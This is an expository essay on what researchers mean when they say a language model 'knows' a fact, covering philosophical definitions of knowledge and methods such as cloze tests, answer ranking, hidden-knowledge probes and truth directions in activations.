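# What researchers mean when they say a language model "knows" something

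## What knowing ordinarily requires and what can be measured in a model

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Researchers often write that a model "knows" a fact, but they mean different things by it. Some mean that the model answers a question correctly. Others mean that they can recover the answer from the numbers the model computes while producing an output, whatever that output is. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) found that researchers used the word rather haphazardly in work on language models. They also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a third computer scientists, and asked whether language models know anything in practice. Among the philosophers, 54% answered no and 11% yes, while among the computer scientists, 31% answered no and 34% yes. Fierro and colleagues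 suspect that the two groups disagree partly because they start from different definitions of knowledge.

Whether a model counts as knowing a fact can depend on the definition of knowledge, as an example from *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) shows. The researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called B58, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761. It gave "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" close to zero, and "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 sampled answers. The researchers then paired the question with each candidate answer and fed the model's internal numbers for each pair to a small classifier, which they had trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones. The classifier ranked "Volvo Buses" first of six, with a score of 0.465, and "BMW" fifth, with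 0.024.

Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model knew who makes the bus but failed to express it. Someone judging only by the model's answers would conclude that it didn't know. The correct answer's score of 0.465, on a scale from 0 to 1, doesn't fit either conclusion very well. The other answers scored even lower, but a top score below one half might, in a person, count as a good hunch.

### The ordinary concept

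Knowledge here means knowing that something is so, as distinct from knowing a person or knowing how to ride a bicycle. This kind of knowledge requires truth. "She knows that BMW makes the bus, but BMW doesn't make it" is a contradiction, while the same sentence with "believes" just reports a mistake. This makes "know" a factive verb, one that can apply only if the thing known is true, unlike "believe". The philosopher Timothy Williamson (2000), in *A State of Mind*, offers a test. "I guessed incorrectly that he was guilty" makes sense, but "I knew incorrectly that he was guilty" is a contradiction.

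People sometimes seem to speak as if someone can know something false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001, revised 2017) gives the example of people who "knew" that Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election, until she lost. Most philosophers who study knowledge hear this as exaggeration. Allan Hazlett has argued since 2010 that "S knows p" can be true even if p is false. On his view, listeners usually infer p from the sentence, but p is not part of its literal meaning, just as listeners infer from "some of the guests left" that not all of them did. Buckwalter's *Factive Verbs and Protagonist Projection* challenges this view with five experiments in which people chose or judged paraphrases of such sentences. The results suggest that speakers use the sentences non-literally, to describe the situation from the point of view of the person in it.

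*Proof That Knowledge Entails Truth* argues by deduction rather than from usage. Suppose that Anna knows that Q, and that Q is false. Whoever knows that Q knows whether or not Q. But if Q is false, knowing whether or not Q means knowing that not-Q. Anna would then know both Q and not-Q, which is impossible. Anyone who thinks falsehoods can be known has to reject one of these three premises. The second seems the most open to challenge, since they might also say that Anna can know whether or not Q by "knowing" the wrong answer. Several recent defenders of this view still require what is known to be approximately true, so they would not count "BMW makes the Volvo B58" as knowledge.

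Factivity makes knowledge awkward to measure. Williamson describes a well-informed citizen who has not yet heard that an assassin has just killed Lincoln. The citizen knew shortly before that Lincoln was President, but no longer knows it because it is no longer true. Nothing has changed inside the citizen's head, so an instrument that registered only what happens there would give the same reading before and after. Williamson still counts knowing as a state of mind, because he thinks some states of mind depend on the world outside. Readings of a model's internal numbers have the same limitation as the instrument's. Gekhman and colleagues needed an answer key, which they took from the database Wikidata, before they could call any ranking knowledge.

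A true belief can fall short of knowledge. Suppose that William flips a coin and is confident, for no reason, that it will land tails. If it does, he was right, but he did not know. Under the traditional definition, therefore, S knows that p if and only if p is true, S believes that p, and S is justified in believing that p. Justification is whatever makes a true belief more than a lucky guess, such as good reasons or a reliable source.

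Belief in this definition means outright belief, which is close to being sure. Philosophers distinguish it from credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone can have a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow without believing outright that it will. There is some doubt about whether knowledge requires outright belief. Colin Radford (1966) imagined an examinee, Albert, who correctly answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603 but thinks he is guessing. Albert gets so many of these questions right that he must once have learned the history. Radford held that Albert knows the date without believing it. Some critics reply that he believes it tacitly, others that he does not know it. Albert resembles Gemma in the Volvo case, except that he produces the right answer.

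There may also be a weaker sense of "know". A teacher who wonders how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria may count those who answer "Vienna" without asking for their reasons. Tests of factual question answering score models in much the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who accept this weaker sense think there is also a stronger one, which is what a theory of knowledge should study.

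### Right by luck

*Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) showed that the three conditions are not enough for knowledge. The argument relies on two assumptions: that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that justification carries over from a belief to whatever the person correctly deduces from it.

Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know either fact. His belief is true and he has strong evidence for it. Yet he does not know it, because the coins in his own pocket make it true and all his evidence concerns the coins in Jones's.

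Gettier was criticizing then-recent definitions of knowledge by Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer. *Where Did It Come From?* (Williamson, 2022) corrects the popular story that philosophers had defined knowledge as justified true belief since Plato.

Many philosophers responded by adding a condition against luck. The simplest version requires that the belief not be true merely by luck, but some luck is harmless. A person who wins an encyclopedia in a raffle and reads it can learn a good deal. A more exact version, called safety, requires that the belief be true in all nearby situations in which the person holds it. Smith's belief fails, since he could easily have had nine coins in his pocket and would have believed the same thing. "Nearby" remains vague, however. (Other proposals require a reliable process behind the belief, or that the person would not have held the belief if it had been false.)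 Linda Zagzebski argued in 1994 that no extra condition will help if it is logically independent of truth, because one can start with a justified belief that meets the condition but is false, then change the story so that the belief is true by accident. For example, Mary mistakes her husband's brother for her husband and believes that her husband is in the living room. Her belief is true only because her husband happens to be there too.

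Williamson instead treats knowledge as basic. Knowledge requires truth, but it does not follow that knowledge can be defined as truth plus other ingredients. Similarly, everything red is coloured, but nobody can say what to add to being coloured to get red without mentioning red. He proposes that knowing is the most general factive mental state, so anyone who sees that it is raining, or remembers that it rained, knows it. This gives no checklist to apply to a machine, but it does not relax the standard, since Williamson accepts that knowledge requires safety, though not as part of a definition. On either response, neither a false belief nor a belief like Smith's is knowledge.

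### What a model computes

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) uses the phrase "Mike Trout plays for the" to explain how a language model works. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. At every layer, it computes a new list for each token using only the current lists of that token and the tokens before it. These lists are the model's activations. Only the last token's list can carry information from the whole phrase, so researchers looking for a model's judgement about a sentence usually look at or near the end of the sentence.

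The model computes its output probabilities, one for every token that could come next, from the last token's list at the final layer. Here "Angels", the name of Trout's team, should get a high probability. To write text, the model picks a token from this distribution, appends it and repeats the process. The probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. If "Volvo" had a probability of 0.2 and "Buses" had 0.1 after "Volvo", the answer "Volvo Buses" would have a probability of 0.02. This is the probability of producing those particular words, which is not straightforwardly a credence because it can be low for a correct answer just because the model spreads its probability over many ways of phrasing it.

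To read anything from activations, researchers need an instrument, and the usual one is a probe: a small classifier that they train to predict some property of the input, such as the truth of a statement, from the activations. A linear probe computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the list of activations and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, b is a single number, and the sigmoid function converts the total, w·h + b, into a number between 0 and 1. Real activation lists have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this example uses two, with w = (1.5, −2) and b = −0.5. A statement with activations h = (2, 0.5) gives 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the sigmoid of 1.5 is about 0.82. Another statement, with h = (0.5, 1), gives 0.75 − 2 − 0.5 = −1.75, and the sigmoid of −1.75 is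 about 0.15. With a cut-off at 0.5, the probe classifies the first statement as true and the second as false.

If b changes to −3.5 and everything else stays the same, the outputs fall to about 0.18 and 0.01. The "Volvo Buses" statement still ranks first, but the probe now classifies both statements as false because both score below 0.5. Changing b affects the classification but not the ranking, which depends only on w and h.

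To set w and b, researchers run statements they have labelled true or false through the model and adjust the two values until the outputs are close to 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann note that researchers intend the output as a subjective probability, or credence. But because people chose the labels and fitted the weights, researchers need a further argument to show that the output is the model's credence rather than a useful statistic about its activations.

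### Defining by measuring

An operational definition says what a term means by giving a procedure for measuring it. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) define a model as knowing whether a conclusion is valid, at a given layer, to the degree that a linear classifier can predict validity from that layer's activations. The model expresses this knowledge to the degree that validity can be predicted from its answer. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) train one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model will choose. When the first probe is right, they treat the model as having the knowledge in a form that a linear probe can reach. Such definitions are attractive because two laboratories can apply them to the same model and compare numbers,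 which would be hard to do with "justified true belief".

A measurement procedure may count cases as knowledge that the ordinary concept excludes. One common test credits a model with a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". As Fierro and colleagues point out, a model may answer Berlin there and Hamburg when the wording changes, and its correct answer then looks more like William's coin than like knowledge.

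A procedure may also miss cases that the concept includes. Villuri and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, and asked whether each followed from its premises. The model answered YES every time, so a test based on its answers would find no ability to tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. But a linear probe on the model's activations, tested on forms of argument it wasn't trained on, scored a valid conclusion higher than an invalid one about 96% of the time. If that ability counts as knowledge, a test based on the model's answers would miss it.

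The same experiment shows a subtler error, which is measuring something that happens to coincide with the target. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, leaving nothing for the conclusion to follow from, a probe still ranked valid arguments above invalid ones about 82% of the time. Much of what it detected was how plausible the conclusion sounded on its own. A high score therefore does not establish that a probe has found the property it is named after.

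Researchers' definitions of what a model knows or believes fall into four families:

- **Answers:** a model knows a fact if it gives the right answer, or ranks right answers above wrong ones.
- **Probes:** a model knows a fact if a trained probe can read the fact from its activations.
- **Consistency:** a model believes a statement if its activations contain a signal that is high for the statement and correspondingly low for its negation.
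- **Prediction:** a model knows a fact if its predictions could not succeed without it.

For each family of definitions, we can ask whether something must be true to count as known, and whether being right by luck counts as knowing.

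## Knowledge as giving or ranking the right answer

The most direct way to find out whether a model knows a fact is to ask it. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) turned this into a definition that many researchers have since used. They treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, born in, Florence. They say a model knows the fact if it correctly fills in the missing word in a cloze sentence such as "Dante was born in ___".

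This definition is weak because one success is enough. Stricter definitions require the model to give the right answer for every wording of the question, or to get the consequences of the fact right as well.

### Filling a gap

For most facts, Petroni and colleagues used one template per relation, such as "[S] was born in [O]" for birthplaces. They filled in the subject, had six models rank about 21,000 words for the gap, and gave a model credit if the right word came first. Google's 2018 model BERT-large, which reads the text on both sides of a gap, did best overall. On about 34,000 facts from Wikidata, it ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time, averaged over relations. Always choosing the relation's most common object would have scored 22.0%. BERT-large scored 74.5% on relations such as "capital of", where each subject has a different object.

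Whether a model counts as knowing a fact can depend on how its answers are scored. The composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in Florence. BERT-large gave Rome and Florence almost the same probability, about 0.17 each, but ranked Rome first, so by this definition it did not know where Conti was born. For the party of the Australian politician Gordon Scholes, it ranked "Labour" first, which was marked wrong because the answer key used the party's own spelling, "Labor". Petroni and colleagues warned that the scoring can also err in the model's favor, since a model can get an answer right just because two names often occur together in its training text.

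The results also depend on how the prompt is worded. Petroni and colleagues found that other templates sometimes worked better and sometimes worse, and argued that their figures were therefore a lower bound on what the models know. This follows only if answering correctly in at least one wording counts as knowing. If a model must answer correctly in every wording, the result from a single template is an upper bound.

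Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether models give the right answer when the same fact is worded differently. They collected 328 wordings for 38 relations, such as "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___", and made the task easier by letting the models choose only among possible objects of the relation. BERT-large got 48.1% of the facts right with the original templates, 65.7% in at least one wording, and 29.5% in every wording. So the same model knows about two thirds of these facts or fewer than one third, depending on whether the definition requires a right answer in some wording or in every wording.

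Consistency alone does not show knowledge. A baseline that always gives the most common object is perfectly consistent but right only 23.1% of the time. BERT-large, by comparison, gave the same answer to both wordings in 61.1% of pairs.

Kassner and Schütze's *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) tested models on fill-in-the-blank sentences that had been negated or had a misleading word put in front of them, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". According to Elazar and colleagues, this work and a related study showed that models tend to generate both a fact and its negation. If a model completes "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with the same word, it is hard to treat the first completion as evidence that it knows what birds can do.

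*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) counts a fact as *encoded* if a model succeeds on some prompts, but as *known* only if it succeeds on every one. The paper tests 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, sampling eight responses to each question from each model. A model succeeds on a question if more than half of its gradable responses are correct. To show that a fact is encoded, the model must succeed on at least one of two prompts that reproduce the Wikipedia passage leading up to it. To show that it knows the fact, it must succeed on all four ordinary questions, which ask for the fact in both directions, with two wordings for each. For example, one question might ask where Oasis played their first gig, and another which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

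GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but they did not know 26–34% of them when they had to answer immediately, and 11–12% when they could generate reasoning first. In 104 statistical tests, Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in the overall distribution of scores between questions that stayed close to Wikipedia's text and more natural ones, though a model may still get a particular fact right in one wording and wrong in another. Direction made a clearer difference. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text, and 74% when the question reversed that order.

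### Getting the consequences right

A person who knows that platypuses are mammals usually also knows related facts, such as that they have fur. Several philosophical accounts of knowledge include connections like this. Fierro and colleagues adapted five accounts to language models and asked survey respondents to rate a statement of each from 1 (disagree completely) to 5 (agree completely). The table counts ratings of 1 or 2 as disagreement and 4 or 5 as agreement.

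| Definition | A model knows p if and only if | Philosopher cited | Philosophers surveyed | Computer scientists surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | p is true and the model believes p in a strict sense | Crispin Sartwell | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
| Justified true belief | p is true, the model believes p, and it or its inference is partly interpretable | Robert Nozick | 47% agree, 34% disagree | 57% agree |
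| Knowledge as basic | the model's "knowledge bank" includes p | Timothy Williamson | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
| Virtue | p is true, the model believes p, and only truthfulness motivates the belief | Linda Zagzebski | 62% agree | 57% agree |
| Prediction | the model probably knows, in the true-belief sense, both p and the relevant consequences of p | J. L. Austin | 60% disagree | 36% disagree, 31% agree |

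In the ordinary sense they use, a model believes p if it assigns p high confidence compared with the alternatives. The strict sense has three conditions:

1. The model believes p.
2. It believes everything that follows from p.
3. It believes nothing that implies that p is false.

The second condition is a form of closure under implication. A set of beliefs is closed under implication if it contains everything that follows from its members.

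Fierro and colleagues illustrated the conditions with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and the statement that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model fails the third condition. Fierro and colleagues conclude that it does not know, in the true-belief sense, that platypuses are mammals. They think it does know this in the justified sense, because it gave a correct step-by-step explanation, and in the predictive sense, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is right most of the time.

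Llama probably didn't contradict itself. When people say that mammals don't lay eggs, they don't rule out exceptions, just as they don't when they say that birds fly. In its step-by-step explanation, Llama described the group that platypuses belong to as mammals that lay eggs. A person who gave all these answers would probably get credit for knowing what a platypus is.

The third condition also excludes too much. Fierro and colleagues found the contradiction by joining two of the model's answers into a single belief. But if joining beliefs is allowed, any two contradictory beliefs can be combined into one that cannot be true. In standard logic, everything follows from such a belief, including the falsity of any p. A model with even one pair of contradictory beliefs would then know nothing, not even that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and the same would be true of most people.

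The second condition is just as demanding. Anyone who believes the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem, including those nobody has thought of yet. Fierro and colleagues support the condition by quoting a much weaker remark from Sartwell, that nobody can believe Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes) without having *any* related beliefs. Philosophers who defend closure usually mean a milder principle, that someone who knows p and competently deduces q from it thereby knows q. This principle doesn't require a person who hasn't made the deduction to believe q.

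A more workable test would check a sample of relevant consequences, as the predictive definition allows. Researchers who edit facts inside models already do something similar. If they change a model's answer about which team Lionel Messi plays for, they check whether its answers about his league and country of residence change too. It is hard to decide which consequences are relevant, and how many a model can miss and still count as knowing the fact.

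### Whose definitions are they?

Some of the philosophers in the table did not hold the views beside their names. This affects what the survey can tell us.

Nozick famously rejected justification as a condition on knowledge. Roughly, his 1981 account says that a person knows p if p is true, the person believes it, and the belief tracks the truth: the person would not believe p if p were false, and would believe it if p were true. Fierro and colleagues also describe Gettier's 1963 paper as a challenge to Nozick's definition, but Nozick's account came 18 years later and was partly a response to the problem Gettier had raised. Applying Nozick's account to a model would lead to a different test, in which we would ask whether the model would have answered differently if the fact had been different, and we wouldn't need a rationale.

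Nozick is also one of the best-known critics of closure, even in its milder form. On his view, I can know that I have hands without knowing that I'm not a brain in a vat, because if I were a brain in a vat, I would still believe I wasn't.

The mismatch with Williamson is more serious. He takes knowledge to be basic but also factive, meaning that only truths can be known. The "knowledge bank" definition has no truth condition, and Fierro and colleagues' formal appendix drops the axiom that whatever is known is true. A model with "Hamburg is the capital of Germany" in its knowledge bank would therefore know this falsehood. Fierro and colleagues acknowledge that on the simplest reading of the definition, where a model knows whatever it states, knowledge is indistinguishable from belief, and they recommend using other definitions. When 84% of the philosophers rejected this definition, they were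 not rejecting Williamson's view.

The source for the predictive definition is Austin's essay "Other Minds", which is better known for comparing "I know" with "I promise" than for any theory of prediction.

The ratings of the true-belief definition are also hard to interpret because Fierro and colleagues left out closure to keep the survey short, so the ratings provide little evidence about the strict notion of belief. The sample was small, with about 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists, all volunteers recruited mainly through mailing lists.

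Different definitions of knowledge may explain only part of the two groups' disagreement about language models. The groups differ on true belief, but the justified and virtue definitions were the two most popular in both. Only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists said that non-human entities cannot know, though the question may have made some of them think of animals. When asked whether language models could have knowledge in theory, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists said yes. Perhaps the groups differ as much in their picture of what language models are as in their idea of knowledge.

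### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

All the definitions so far rely mainly on what a model produces. But producing an answer can be harder than recognizing it. When Calderon and colleagues turned their questions into multiple choice, the reversed questions were no longer harder than the direct ones. Gekhman and colleagues therefore define knowledge by ranking. For a given question, they take a set of correct answers and a set of plausible incorrect ones, form every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, and apply a scoring method that uses the model to give each answer a number. The degree of knowledge is then

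K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

The full definition averages K over all wordings of the question. Knowledge is always relative to a scoring method, and the model knows the fact perfectly under a given method if K equals 1, which means that every correct answer outranks every incorrect one in every wording.

The Volvo B58 question from the previous section has two correct candidate answers and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs. Gekhman and colleagues scored the answers in four ways:

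| Answer | Correct? | Probability | Length-adjusted probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
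| **K** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

The first method uses the probability that the model generates the answer, and the second adjusts it so that longer answers are not at a disadvantage. For P(True), the researchers show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct, and record the probability of a positive reply. In the P(True) column, "Volvo Buses" scores higher than BMW, BMW engines and Stellantis, but ties with BMW Group, which doesn't count as a win. "Volvo" scores higher than only BMW engines and Stellantis, bringing the total to five wins in eight comparisons.

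These three methods are *external* because they use only the model's output probabilities, while the probe is *internal* because it reads activations. The probe gets all eight pairs right, but one by a narrow margin, with "Volvo" scoring 0.080 and "BMW Group" 0.065. K doesn't depend on the size of the difference, so a model can have perfect knowledge in this sense even when the margins are very small.

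A model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if an internal method finds more knowledge than every external method does:

average K (internal) > highest average K (any external method) + Δ,

where Δ is a margin that excludes insignificant differences.

To test for hidden knowledge, Gekhman and colleagues used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They chose these topics because the answers are hard to guess and easy to grade. They tested Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2, in versions with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and had another language model compare them with the answer key. They added the key's answer for the 64% of questions where it was missing from the samples.

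The probe found more knowledge than any of the three external methods for every model and every relation. The gap averaged 40% and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. These figures are relative, so if the best external method gave a K of 0.5, a 40% gap would mean the probe gave 0.7. P(True) was always the best external method, so when asked, the models could still recognize some of what they failed to generate.

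For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the researchers added the right answer, the probe ranked it above every wrong one in 9% of all questions. Under stricter conditions, including that the right answer have a probability below 0.01, the figure was 7.2%. Gekhman and colleagues describe these as facts that a model knows perfectly but practically never generates.

In another experiment, they used the probe to choose one answer from all the candidates, including the right answer from the key. Its first choice was correct for 32.0% of the questions, compared with 21.2% when the model simply answered. The probe's choice was still wrong about two thirds of the time, and without the answer key, the ranking alone does not distinguish a perfectly known fact from one of these mistakes.

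To save computation, Gekhman and colleagues also used only one wording of each question, although the definition covers every wording. The problem Elazar and colleagues found in the cloze test could therefore arise here too.

### In the model or in the scorer?

Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe to recognize correct answers, using 2,000 questions about the same four relations, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. They used questions that the model already answered correctly, because otherwise the probe might have learned to detect whether the model knows an answer to the question instead of whether a given answer is right. Since the probe has seen thousands of labelled answers, the knowledge might belong to it rather than to the model.

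Knowledge of individual facts seems to lie in the model rather than the probe. The researchers removed training questions that overlapped with the test, so the probe could not have learned from them who makes the Volvo B58. A linear probe is also too simple to store much about the world, and this one did almost as well with half the training data. The information linking the B58 to Volvo Buses must therefore come mostly from Gemma's activations. The labels show the probe which weighted sum of those activations goes with being correct, but Gemma may contain the information without using any such sum itself. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) argues more generally that a probe's success shows what information is available in a model, not what the model uses.

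The labels make the comparison uneven, because the probe was trained to recognize correct answers and the external methods had no training for the task. The definition requires the internal method to beat *every* external method, but Gekhman and colleagues tried only three. A classifier trained on output probabilities, or P(True) with a few worked examples in the prompt, would also count as external and might do better. In principle, an external method could even be very close to a probe, because there are so many possible tokens that the full list of output probabilities nearly determines the final-layer activations. Whether a model counts as having hidden knowledge therefore depends on how elaborate the methods applied to its outputs are allowed to be. The gap could also be larger than 40%, since the researchers tried only one kind of internal method and there may be a better one.

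Villuri and colleagues found that a simple external method can close most of such a gap. In their experiment with the small model that always answered YES, the difference between the model's output scores for YES and NO ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones about 89% of the time without any training, compared with 96% for the probe. The YES score was higher in every case. Moving the cut-off raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. In versions of the model with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage in ranking shrank to about one percentage point.

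They conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the outputs but is obscured by a badly placed threshold. This applies only partly to Gekhman and colleagues, whose measure compares answers to the same question. A misplaced threshold does not affect how those answers rank, so it cannot explain the 40% figure they report. The tasks also differ, since one involves judging an argument whose premises are in the prompt and the other involves recalling facts such as who married whom.

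Another criticism by Villuri and colleagues may apply more easily to other studies. When the models had to write conclusions instead of judging them, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as probes of the activations did, because the models often failed by writing fragments. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a study of models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly, has a similar result. A probe chose a correct answer out of four samples for 34 of 39 questions, while a selector that used only features such as length did so for 35. Most groups of samples contained an answer that the grading program couldn't read, and avoiding it was often enough to choose correctly. After the author replaced the unreadable answers, the probe chose correctly for 27 of 32 questions,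 compared with about 21 expected by chance.

The probe in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment may have relied partly on visible features of the answers. The correct answers in its training data were the model's most likely responses, while the incorrect ones came from much more random sampling. The probe could therefore have learned to score tidy-looking answers higher, and the answers added from the key are tidy. Tidiness can't fully explain the results, since the probe ranked "BMW" below "Volvo" and both look equally tidy. But the comparison would be more convincing if it included a scorer given only the text of the question and answer.

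In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's activations carry information about its own knowledge that another model's activations lack. They trained probes to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer correctly. Some probes read that model's activations, and others read those of a different model given the same question. Over all questions, the other model's activations usually worked about as well, partly because models tend to fail on the same questions. On factual questions, the models were both right or both wrong about 80% of the time. On questions that only one of the two models got right, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. Activations therefore seem to carry some information about the model's own stock of facts, but the advantage is modest, and predicting whether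 a model will be right is a different task from picking out the right answer.

### Hidden, or hard to recall

Calderon and colleagues explain "hidden" knowledge as facts that a model has stored but recalls only in some contexts, rather than facts it is keeping back. The right prompt may therefore bring out knowledge that seems reachable only with a probe. This fits their finding that rare facts are nearly as likely to be encoded as popular ones but are much harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. Among the encoded facts, recall was about 21 points lower for those from the least visited pages.

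Reasoning before answering can help a model recall stored facts. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off, mostly on simple factual questions that leave little to reason about. It measured how often at least one of up to 100 sampled answers was correct. Reasoning raised this figure for every model and dataset, nearly doubling it in some cases. Both settings allowed the same number of attempts, so extra chances to guess do not explain the difference.

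Part of the benefit came from the extra tokens regardless of their content, apparently because they gave the model room for more computation. With its reasoning replaced by "Let me think." repeated to the same length, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 26.2% of one set of questions correctly, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. The rest of the benefit seems to come from recalling related facts. Giving the model a short list of facts from its reasoning, with any statement of the answer left out, produced most of the improvement even with reasoning switched off. Recalling facts this way can also mislead a model, since wrong answers were more common when the reasoning included made-up facts.

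These experiments avoid the doubt about the scorer, because the model itself produces the answer and no probe is trained on labelled examples. They make it more plausible that models store facts they normally fail to give. They leave open whether these are the same facts a probe would rank first.

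## Knowledge as information a trained probe can read

Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe to compare candidate answers to a question. A truth probe has the simpler task of classifying a single statement, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", as true or false.

By this definition, a model knows whether statements of some kind are true if a probe trained on labelled examples can tell true from false in new statements of that kind. The model doesn't have to answer anything, so trouble recalling or expressing a fact shouldn't matter. The weights of a linear probe define a direction in activation space, which researchers call a truth direction if true and false statements separate along it.

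How well a probe works on new statements depends a lot on how much they differ from the ones it was trained on. A probe that works on statements about unfamiliar cities may fail on statements about animals, or on statements about the same cities that contain "not". Since 2023, much of the debate about truth probes has been over such failures and whether the models or the probes cause them.

### Building a truth probe

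Researchers start with statements they can confidently label true or false. For *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) filled in templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" and "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'". They kept to simple, undisputed facts that Meta's LLaMA-2 models had very likely learned, since a probe can't find a fact the model never learned.

Researchers must also choose which token and layer a probe reads. To find where LLaMA-2-13B might represent whether a statement is true, Marks and Tegmark gave it the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", followed by "This statement is:". They then replaced its activations, one token and one layer at a time, with those from "The city of Toronto is in Canada", and measured how far each swap shifted the model's output toward "TRUE". Swaps at the city's name had an effect, as expected,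 but so did swaps at the statement's last word and full stop. They therefore trained their probes on the activations at the full stop, using layer 15 for this model.

Ending every statement with the same full stop helps. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) left out the full stop, so that each statement ended in the word that made it true or false. A direction fitted to the first layer's input, before the model had computed anything, then separated true from false slightly better than chance. With the full stop in place, a direction fitted there did no better than chance.

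Then the researchers fit the weights, usually by adjusting them to match the labels, a method called logistic regression. Marks and Tegmark proposed a method that needs no adjusting. They average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false).

A statement's score is θ·h, where h is its list of activations after subtracting the mean of the whole dataset.

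The two methods can give different directions. Suppose that activations have only two entries, x and y, that making a statement true always adds 2 to x, and that the topic of the statement shifts both entries together:

| Statement | Activations (x, y) | Difference of means, θ = (2, 0) | Logistic regression, w = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, topic A | (3, 2) | 6 | 1 |
| True, topic B | (−1, −2) | −2 | 1 |
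| False, topic A | (1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| False, topic B | (−3, −2) | −6 | −1 |

The difference of means recovers the shift that truth causes, but with a cut-off at zero it misclassifies two of the four statements because the topic interferes. Logistic regression finds a direction that cancels the topic and classifies all four correctly, although that isn't the direction in which truth shifts the activations. So if knowing means a probe can read the answer, logistic regression is the better method. For a claim about how the model represents truth, the difference of means is probably the better guess. In causal tests, Marks and Tegmark found that shifting activations along the difference of means usually changed the model's verdicts more than shifting them along the logistic regression direction.

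The two methods often classify about equally well. Marks and Tegmark found this for the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, but not for the one with 7 billion. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed a similar difference from only 50 multiple-choice questions. In five models, its accuracy in choosing answers was within 2.1 percentage points of logistic regression's.

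The meaning of a difference in activations depends on which activations are subtracted. Armstrong and colleagues subtracted the activations for a question with no answer from those for the same question with its correct answer. The resulting direction captured the presence of an answer rather than its correctness, and it chose correctly on 27.6% of four-option science questions in Gemma-2-2B, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When they subtracted the activations for wrong answers instead, the direction chose correctly on 66.5%, compared with 44.4% for the model's own output probabilities.

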